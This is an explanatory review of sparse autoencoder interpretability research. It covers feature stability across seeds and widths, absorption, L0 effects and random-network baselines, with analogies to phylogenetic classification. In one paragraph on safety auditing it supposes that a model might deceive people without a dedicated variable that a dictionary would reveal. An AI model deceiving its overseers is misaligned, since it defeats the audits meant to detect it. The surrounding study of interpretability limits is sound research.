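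If one of the features gets the label "surprise", the researcher can have someone mark which headlines express surprise and then check whether those get more clicks. This check doesn't use the SAE, so the finding about readers would stand even if the feature had missed half the surprising headlines or come entirely from the training text. Similarly, researchers used SAEs to notice that a larger version of the OLMo2 language model was better than a smaller one at archaic spellings, which anyone can test on the models' output.

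Peng, Movva and colleagues also count research on how language models work internally as discovery. In one case, a model wrote a line ending in "grab it" and rhymed it with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. This is a claim about the model's computation, so labelling texts can't confirm it. A feature could be active at the right moment without affecting what the model wrote, so the researchers ran intervention experiments to test whether it had an effect. The dictionary helped to find the hypothesis here too, but the hypothesis is true only if the feature is, or at least closely tracks, something the later computation uses.

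In an exchange that the researcher Sam Marks copied to LessWrong, a member of the DeepMind team also called finding unknown concepts promising, but "a weaker claim" than the original hope of dividing activations completely into clear concepts.

### What a useful summary can support

Whether pluralism is enough depends on the claim someone wants to make.

| Claim | Is a useful summary enough? |
|---|---|
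| Surprising headlines get more clicks | Yes, if someone checks the headlines directly |
| This text is probably about red squares | Yes, for text like that used to test the feature |
| The model planned its rhyme in advance | No, the planned word must affect what the model writes |
| The model will follow the same rule on unfamiliar inputs | No, the summary must match the rule the model uses |
| The model has no variable for deception | No, the dictionary must not have missed one |

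A summary can match a network's output on all the data and still be wrong about the rule the network uses, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. For the network that adds x and y but has only seen pairs with y = x², the formula x + x² matches the output on every training example, but it gives 6 instead of 9 for x = 2 and y = 7. More examples from the same curve would never expose the difference, but a researcher could find it by trying pairs off the curve or by working out how the network uses y. Useful summaries can still predict the output well on new inputs that resemble the old ones, but safety auditors often worry about the inputs that don't.

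It is even harder to show that a model lacks a variable. In the coloured-shapes example, an auditor searching the composed dictionary would find no feature for "blue", even if the next layer reads colour separately. Similarly, someone who treats features as summaries can report that a dictionary has no feature for deception, but can't infer that the model has no such variable. That inference would require evidence that the dictionary captures everything the later layers use, in a form the auditor would recognise. Even then, a model might deceive people without a dedicated variable, just as the chess program prefers a move without storing the reason.

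## Do different dictionaries of the same model agree?

If a network has categories of its own, two careful attempts to find them should give similar results. The pheneticists expected classifications to stabilize as they added more characters, so two separate sets of characters from the same organisms should have produced much the same groups. Biologists call this agreement congruence, and they began testing for it in the 1960s.

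### Congruence between classifications

Mosquitoes suit the test well because a larva lives in water and looks nothing like the adult. In 1963 the taxonomist F. James Rohlf classified species of the genus *Aedes* twice, once from the larvae and once from the adults. The two classifications agreed only moderately. Michener and Sokal ran two tests of the same idea on a group of bees in 1966 and also found partial agreement. These results were a problem for the hope of a single general-purpose classification, though some of the disagreement could have come from measuring too few characters. Rohlf later proposed checking this by splitting all the characters at random many times and seeing how well the halves agreed. If random halves agree better than the larval and adult classifications do, the two life stages carry different information.

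Protein sequences gave a more impressive result. In 1982 David Penny, L. R. Foulds and M. D. Hendy built trees for the same 11 species from five different proteins. There are 34,459,425 possible trees for 11 species, so random trees would hardly ever look alike. The five trees were far more similar than would be expected by chance, though not identical. The researchers presented this as a test of evolution, since without a shared history there would be no reason to expect similar trees.

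### How a biased method can agree with itself

Felsenstein's result of 1978, that parsimony can converge on a false tree, limits what congruence can prove. Take four species, where W and X are each other's closest relatives, and so are Y and Z. W and Y evolve quickly:

```
W ──fast──●──slow──●──fast── Y
          │        │
         slow     slow
          │        │
          X        Z
```

Every character has two possible states. Suppose it has a 40% chance of changing along each fast branch and a 10% chance along each slow one, including the branch in the middle. Some characters then divide the species into two matching pairs. Out of 1,000 characters, the expected numbers are:

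| Pairs that match | Characters |
|---|---|
| W with X, Y with Z (the true tree) | 68 |
| W with Y, X with Z | 124 |
| W with Z, X with Y | 52 |

Parsimony selects the pairing that most of these characters support. It joins W and Y because they often change independently and end up in the same state. With only 100 characters, the expected counts are about 7 and 12, so the true tree will sometimes come out by chance. With 10,000, they are 682 and 1,242, and parsimony will almost always be wrong. Checking the result by dividing those characters into two sets of 5,000 would give the same false tree from both.

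Agreement between separate proteins is better evidence than agreement between two halves of one dataset, because separate proteins can evolve in different ways. But if all five proteins had evolved quickly in the same species, one method could have produced the same error five times. Training a second dictionary from a new random seed is an even weaker test, because the activations, text and training rule stay the same.

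### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. They then paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features met this standard. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

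The threshold is lenient, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. But chance cannot explain the matches between the two runs, because Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is nearly always within 0.1 of zero.

With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Yet the feature matched to it in the second dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

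Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection. Another group had used SAEs from that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two runs should converge on the same features if they use the same training rule, their samples represent the same activations, training approaches the best solution, and there is only one best solution. The nine Pythia runs shared a training rule and data, so they presumably disagreed because training was imperfect or because several dictionaries were about equally good.

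Longer training raised the overlap between seeds, so some runs had probably stopped too early. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) suggests that the training method also matters. It replaces the usual encoder, which computes all the feature strengths in one step, with a separate search for a good sparse combination for each activation. Independent runs then agreed substantially more, on both language and vision models. But a more careful encoder does not reliably increase agreement. The five-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues tried made runs on Pythia-160M agree less.

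The evidence for several equally good dictionaries comes from a much larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but this is not directly comparable with 42% because they matched only decoder directions and used a different model and width. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

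The unstable features were mostly rare and responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their rarity, still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones. But together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features lay in a small region. The SAEs found the region but not the individual features. Different runs may therefore be dividing the same region along different directions.

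Standard measures of dictionary quality reveal little of this disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched it. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Auto-interpretation scores did not rise steadily with the amount of data, and in several settings they were higher for dictionaries trained on less data.

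### One direction and the most important features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features most important to a model were less likely than randomly chosen ones to reappear in a second run. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and seeing how much worse the model predicted text. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

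They traced this to massive activations, which are huge values that some networks put in a few entries of the activation, often at the first token. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can build that direction in endless ways. Let it be (1, 0, 0), and suppose the activation is (12, 0, 0):

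```
one aligned feature:   12 × (1, 0, 0)                           total activity 12
run 1:                 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0)   total activity 20
run 2:                 10 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, 0, −0.8)   total activity 20
```

All three are exact. A TopK dictionary limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so it does not favor the first. The features of run 1 have a cosine of only 0.36 with those of run 2, so they would count as unshared. They would also look very important, because deleting one feature from run 1 leaves (6, −8, 0), which is missing half of the dominant direction and has a large error in another direction that the two features had been cancelling. In four models that Delisle and Tan examined, the loss of this cancellation alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from deleting a top feature.

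If this explanation is right, penalising total activity should help, because the aligned feature needs only 12 units. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's dictionaries raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models. These results are strong because changing the supposed cause removed most of the disagreement.

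The features that rebuild the dominant direction don't explain most disagreement between dictionaries, however. They make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and with the direction removed, dictionaries still shared only 44% to 68% of their features overall. The two Gemma models, where one direction dominated less, never had the problem. The small number of such features may also explain why Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed random samples of features, found stable ones more important overall.

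The same dominant direction distorts explained variance. The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, so their high score mostly shows that the SAE has reconstructed the dominant direction.

### Changing the width

Dictionaries of different widths cannot match one to one, so Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features between them. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. When they added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, better reconstruction meant that the smaller one had been missing something, and worse reconstruction meant that the feature duplicated information already there.

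They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's average error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by only 0.29.

The duplicates often come from feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces a broad feature with narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless, since anyone who wants a general "starts with L" feature can find both and combine them.

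Wider dictionaries also merge features. Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features.

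There is solid evidence that smaller dictionaries miss things, but the evidence about indivisible features is weaker because the second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

The effect of dictionary width also depends on the layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that in the early layers of networks trained on molecules, over 80% of a small dictionary's features had a nearly identical direction in a larger dictionary. In other layers, 55% to 65% did.

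### Absorption

A feature can keep the same direction and label but fail to activate on some inputs that fit the label. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that responded to words starting with "S" but not to "short", although the model could spell the word and a simple classifier could identify its first letter from the activation. A separate feature for "short" was active instead. It had absorbed part of the general feature, so its direction included a small "starts with S" component. Removing that component eliminated nearly all of the "short" feature's effect on the model's spelling.

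This happens because the sparsity prior favours using fewer active features. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with "S", so one feature can represent both facts without the SAE needing a second active feature, as with "blue square" in the coloured shapes example.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned each one correctly. When one occurred only together with another, more general feature, the SAE learned the general feature's direction perfectly but switched that feature off whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

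This is a weakness in most of the comparisons above. In the artificial example, the general feature's decoder direction is exactly right, so a test based on decoder directions would show a perfect match. Two dictionaries could have the same direction for "starts with S" but fail on different words. An auditor who relies on the feature for detection would care more about which words it fails on than about its direction.

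### Changing L0

The number of active features (L0) changes what a dictionary learns, even if everything else stays the same. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five features, with two active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution by adding a little of the first feature to each of the other four. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, training subtracted a little of it instead.

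An SAE that isn't allowed to use enough features mixes in others that usually occur with them, because a partly correct guess lowers the average error. The paper calls this hedging and predicts something similar in language models, where a "French poetry" feature might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects seldom occur together.

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average, and the SAE was allowed only 5. Its incorrect dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, held to the same limit, had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from that dictionary wherever it starts. This closely resembles Felsenstein's problem. Different seeds could all lead to the same mixed features, and more data would only make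 the mixtures more consistent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which a dictionary's directions overlap least. They reason that directions become more alike when they mix in features that often occur together. In layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and simple classifiers built from a few features also worked best near that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their features may be mixtures. The method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the right one, because overlap in one Gemma layer stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some features in another layer seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct value.

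A higher L0 can make features less stable in other ways. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when they allowed more active features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature stays active when someone rephrases the text. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, rare features stayed active about 65% of the time with 32 active features per token, but only 50% with 128. Width made little difference. A rare feature often barely ranks among the k strongest, so a small change in wording can push another feature ahead of it. Some rare features may respond to particular words, and those ought to switch off when the words change. But raising L0 to avoid hedging may make detectors of rare concepts less dependable.

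### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle's prediction that larger dictionaries keep the atoms that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. They used about 90 million texts and two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on each model and counted the directions that had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a threshold of 0.7.

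The table gives these figures for three widths. For the Gemini model, it also shows how many directions matched when only the seed changed, or when a new dictionary of the same width had 128 active features instead of the original 32 or 64.

| Width | In all larger dictionaries, Gemini | In all larger dictionaries, Nemotron | Same width, new seed | Same width, more active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
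| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% | 76% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% | 72% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% | 50% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries therefore persisted in all five larger ones. This is evidence against the idea that features simply keep splitting as dictionaries grow. As the dictionaries grew, they kept a similar number of broad features and added more and more narrow ones. When Peng and colleagues instead grouped the texts with k-means, a standard clustering method, the clusters became steadily smaller as their number rose.

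The percentage is lower for both narrower and wider dictionaries, so 70% is the most favourable of these figures. But the theory predicts that the number of persistent features will grow, and in the Gemini model it did, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. In the last row, at a width of 32,768, changing only the seed left 46% of the directions without a match, so most of the loss between widths could come from the randomness of training rather than the change in width.

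They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five different text collections and found that between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%. So a linear method does not automatically find shared directions just because the texts are similar.

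This comparison has two weaknesses, however. Eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset. In one of the other two pairs, one collection held the datasets built from Wikipedia and the other held the rest. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they are often unstable even if the activations contain clear structure. When the data vary almost equally along two components, a small change in the text can rotate both.

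Features that were frequent in both collections were much more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. But almost any method finds frequent patterns more reliably than rare ones, so this result gives little reason to favor the atomic theory over alternatives.

The hierarchy test is more distinctive. The theory predicts that a broad feature which disappears as a dictionary grows should come back in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues used three sets of nested categories, which were the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category they chose the single best feature on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy at every level was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries. The Gemini feature for words starting with "a" shows the predicted dip, in the share of words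 with each beginning that activated it:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the general feature, but the general feature had recovered in the widest dictionary. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could also use 128 active features, which suggests that the limit on active features caused it. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about low L0 but conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that changing the width or sparsity does not cure absorption. Peng and colleagues studied an embedding model, which summarises a whole text, while Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma dictionaries, which describe single tokens inside a language model. Peng and colleagues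 name language model activations as the next thing to test.

Their main experiments also lack a control with an untrained network. The principal components and the clusters both came from the same trained models as the dictionaries, so neither shows how much agreement the texts alone would produce. For example, two dictionaries could agree on first letters because the network learned to represent spelling, or because almost any network preserves some trace of the spelling in its input.

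### Stable features that a network ignores

Repeating the training can expose features that depend on a particular seed, width or set of texts, but not features that result from something all the runs share. For example, dictionaries with different seeds and widths could all learn a feature for the same stretch of the curve in the Apollo Research post, even though the network that adds x and y does not use that feature.

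Comparing networks is closer to the biologists' comparison between proteins, since each network learned its own way of representing text. Peng and colleagues compared the widest dictionaries of their two embedding models by correlating their features' activity across the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. That is far more than chance would produce but only about 8% of the features, and both networks still processed the same texts.

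Unstable features can be misleading too. Massive activations affect which tokens a network attends to, and removing them can badly damage its predictions, so the network depends on the direction they create. Delisle and Tan could identify that direction precisely, although the features TopK dictionaries used to represent it rarely recurred from one dictionary to another. An auditor who discarded every unstable feature would therefore have discarded the components of this direction.

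## Do the features disappear when the learning is taken away?

Two dictionaries can agree because of something their training runs share, such as the text or the sparsity rule. Researchers can check for this with a null model, in which they remove the supposed cause of a result and run the same method again to see what results remain. If clear features turn up in a network that has learned nothing, then clear features alone are not evidence of learning. Systematists needed a similar test because their programs produced a tree from any table of characters, even a random one.

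### Trees from random characters

Trees built from random data can look convincing. For *Signal, Noise, and Reliability in Molecular Phylogenetic Analyses*, Hillis and Huelsenbeck (1992) generated 8,000 tables of random characters for 5 to 25 species. For the smaller tables, they counted the changes that every possible tree needed. Biologists often took it as a good sign when one tree needed fewer changes than all the others. Nine species have 135,135 possible trees, yet a single tree needed the fewest changes almost half the time with 50 random characters and more than 70% of the time with 500.

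The best tree could also be clearly better than the second-best. With five species and 500 random characters, it needed at least three fewer changes in over a quarter of the tables. Adding more random characters made the best tree stand out more, even though they contained no information about how the species were related.

### Shuffling the characters

James Archie published a randomisation test for this problem in 1989. *Could a Cladogram This Short Have Arisen by Chance Alone?* (Faith and Cranston, 1991) defined a version called the permutation tail probability, or PTP. The biologist first finds the shortest tree for the real table. Then a computer takes each character separately and shuffles its states among the species at random. If three species had spots and six did not, three still have spots after the shuffle, but probably a different three. The computer finds the shortest tree for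 the shuffled table, then repeats the shuffle and the search many times. The PTP is the share of shuffled tables that give a tree at least as short as the real one.

With four species, the calculation is short enough to do exactly. Suppose ten characters each divide A, B, C and O into two pairs. Eight pair A with B, one pairs A with C and one pairs A with O. A character needs one change on the tree that matches its pairing and two on either of the other two trees.

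```
real table:      8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12 changes on the shortest tree
shuffled table:  each character supports each of the 3 pairings with probability 1/3
                 12 changes or fewer only if at least 8 characters agree

PTP = 3 × (180 + 20 + 1) / 3¹⁰ ≈ 0.01
```

Random characters would agree this well about once in a hundred shuffles, so the table passes at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Faith and Cranston found that real data can fail the test. In molecular data for the orders of mammals, the protein alpha crystallin passed easily but alpha haemoglobin did not. In a group of freshwater insects, the characters of the larvae, pupae and adults each failed separately but passed when combined. Data can therefore fail because there is too little of it, even when the species have a shared history.

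Hillis and Huelsenbeck preferred to look at the lengths of all the trees. If characters agree, few trees are nearly as short as the best one, so the distribution of lengths has a long left tail. In simulations with a known history, parsimony usually found the true tree or one close to it when this tail was significantly longer than in random data. Otherwise, the true tree was often far from the shortest.

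### What a significant result leaves open

Passing the shuffling test shows that the characters agree more than they would by chance, but they can agree for a reason other than shared history. In Felsenstein's example, 124 of the 244 characters that divided the species into pairs supported the false pairing of the fast-evolving W and Y. After shuffling, about 81 characters would support each of the three possible pairings. The chance that any pairing would reach 124 is less than one in ten million, so the table would pass easily even though its shortest tree is wrong.

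Data can also pass this test without favouring any one tree. If 50 characters pair A with B and 50 pair A with C, the two trees tie exactly, but the PTP is about 0.001. It is this low because shuffling would give each of the three possible pairings about 33 characters, and would very rarely give any of them as many as 50.

Faith and Cranston's own cases show that data can pass because of structure other than the kind the biologist is looking for. A table of plant chemicals passed at first but failed after they removed species with identical entries, so the duplicates had produced the result. Mitochondrial DNA from four species of crested newt also passed, but when they assumed that each species was a single lineage, they found no significant structure in how the four species were related.

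Researchers must also choose what to randomise. *Permutation Tests and Outgroups* (1996) argued that the usual tests treated outgroups wrongly, which biased the PTP towards finding structure, and proposed a corrected version. The same choice matters for dictionaries, because the network learns to predict text and the dictionary separately learns to describe the network. Researchers have removed each kind of learning in turn.

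### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
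| Initial | The weights the model had before any training |
| Re-randomised | Random weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the learned vectors that represent tokens |
| Control | The trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

The control removes almost all information about the text from the activations. Activations in the randomised networks still carry such information, because the word "paper" enters as the same vector each time.

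For each dictionary, a language model wrote explanations for 100 features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar between trained and randomised versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two models where the team tried it. But the result depends on model size. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one.

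### Features for single words

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had simpler features, and measured this with entropy. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token in its strongest examples, then

```
entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

all activation on one token:              0 bits
activation spread evenly over 8 tokens:   3 bits
```

In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things. In randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout because its features had no consistent meaning and so responded to many different tokens. High entropy is therefore not a good sign in itself. Only the trained networks had some features with both high entropy and a high score.

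Examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. A feature in layer 16 of the same model before training responded to "Fest", and one in a re-randomised network responded to "small". The explanation for the "small" feature was about adjectives of size and the things they describe, which is much more abstract than the feature itself. A reader who saw only that explanation could easily think the network had a concept of size.

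Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a crude measure of abstraction. A feature for a single word can be important, and a feature for a hundred place names might have high entropy without being very abstract. But the experiment does show that the trained networks had something the average scores didn't reflect.

### Why random networks give readable features

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose that the vectors entering a network are sparse sums of directions, and that a layer multiplies them by a random matrix W:

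```
x  = z₁·a₁ + z₂·a₂ + …
Wx = z₁·(Wa₁) + z₂·(Wa₂) + …
```

Multiplication by a random layer changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so a dictionary that could find the sparse pattern before the multiplication may well find it afterwards. If words already have sparse, meaningful features, a random layer can pass on such features without having learned any.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through random two-layer networks with ReLU units, and found that SAEs could describe the outputs fairly sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. This weakens the case for treating a good sparse fit as evidence for the atomic theory, because the noise had no sparse features to preserve. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes in full-size transformers.

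Language may also be a special case. In earlier work on chess-playing transformers, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way a particular word is.

The null model therefore undermines the use of a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but it does not show that the features of trained networks are artefacts. A trained network has to keep track of which word it is reading, so a feature for "small" might be one of its model variables even though a random network yields a similar feature. A feature's absence from random networks would not establish that it is a model variable either. The network that approximates x² acquires its by-products through training, so they would disappear if the learning were taken away,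 but no later computation uses them.

### Freezing half of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues used trained networks but restricted what the dictionary could learn. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions are random and fixed, so training can only adjust when each feature is active and how strongly. In the frozen-encoder version, the detectors are random and fixed, and training adjusts only their thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

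They compared these on explained variance and three other tests. In sparse probing, a simple classifier must recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five features that best indicate it. In causal editing, the experimenter replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The third test, auto-interpretation, measures accuracy in predicting which of 100 texts activate a feature.

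The table gives averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK type on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features per token.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

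No single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on every test, though Korznikov and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that the baselines match them. The nearly frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, but does worst of all on five-feature probing. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing, with 0.69 against 0.72. The fully frozen versions reconstruct activations much less well, reaching only about 0.6 even with JumpReLU SAEs.

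Interpretability varies in the same way. The nearly frozen decoder scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), against 0.90 for full training. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly many for random detectors but far from matching full training. Some of the best features in these two versions had labels such as kind words about people or future deadlines.

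Across two models, three layers in total and several ways of choosing the random values, the fully trained version was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20. With three seeds, the tests have little power, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions are equal.

Causal editing is also less informative outside layer 12. The score averages how often an edit changed the intended fact and how often it left other facts the same, so edits that do nothing could score about 0.5. In the other two layers, the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. These scores may be close because hardly any edit worked.

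### How much a nearly frozen decoder can learn

The nearly frozen decoder produces the most striking results, so it matters how far its columns can move. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within reach of any of its 73,728 columns is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the dictionary must succeed by combining nearly random directions. They also found that after 5% of training, an ordinary SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with a final 0.86, while most of its directions were still close to where they began.

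The calculation is about matching a direction to within a cosine of 0.8. Partial matches are much easier. If r is a column's random starting direction and f is any direction perpendicular to it, the column can move to

```
0.8·r + 0.6·f
```

This has a cosine of 0.6 with f. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong resemblance. Every column can lean this far towards any direction perpendicular to its starting point, and several can lean towards the same one. Their shared part then adds up faster than their unrelated random parts. If n columns are active together, the share of f's squared length that they can rebuild is

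```
0.36n / (0.36n + 0.64)

n = 1:  36%        n = 4:  69%        n = 10:  85%
```

With 160 active features per token, an SAE has some room for such groups, but the calculation shows only that this is possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a rich random dictionary, though they say they have not confirmed this mechanism.

Their own data suggest that the small movements matter. They tried stricter limits, and the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start supplies the extreme case:

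| Minimum cosine with start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Letting each direction turn by 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.56 to 0.68. A dictionary that gains this much has learned something about the activations, so the good results of the nearly frozen version are weak evidence that random directions are as useful as learned ones. They are better evidence that a dictionary can do well without any single direction lining up closely with a true feature, which matters because people label and steer single features.

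Probing scores hardly change in the table because the classifier uses only the features' activity, which the encoder computes. The decoder's directions affect that activity only through training. The same is true of the auto-interpretation score. Freezing the decoder therefore tests whether good scores require learned directions, and they don't. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for testing whether a feature's pattern of activity had to be learned, and it does clearly worse on interpretability.

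Korznikov and colleagues rightly call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". If a poor dictionary does well on a test, the test is too easy, but a good dictionary would do well on it too. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure. This comparison is needed even when an SAE does well on artificial data. The TopK type recovered known features best in their synthetic experiment, but its frozen versions also remained competitive on Gemma.

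### How reliable the benchmarks are

Several of these tests belong to SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six of its measures five times each on the same dictionary, which showed how much the scores vary by chance. To be meaningful, a difference between two single runs had to be at least 0.004 to 0.008 on a probing test with 113 tasks, and 0.035 on one-feature probing with only five datasets.

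With 1,000 features, auto-interpretation scores had to differ by 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. With 200 features, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two single runs, like the one between the nearly frozen and fully trained dictionaries, is therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

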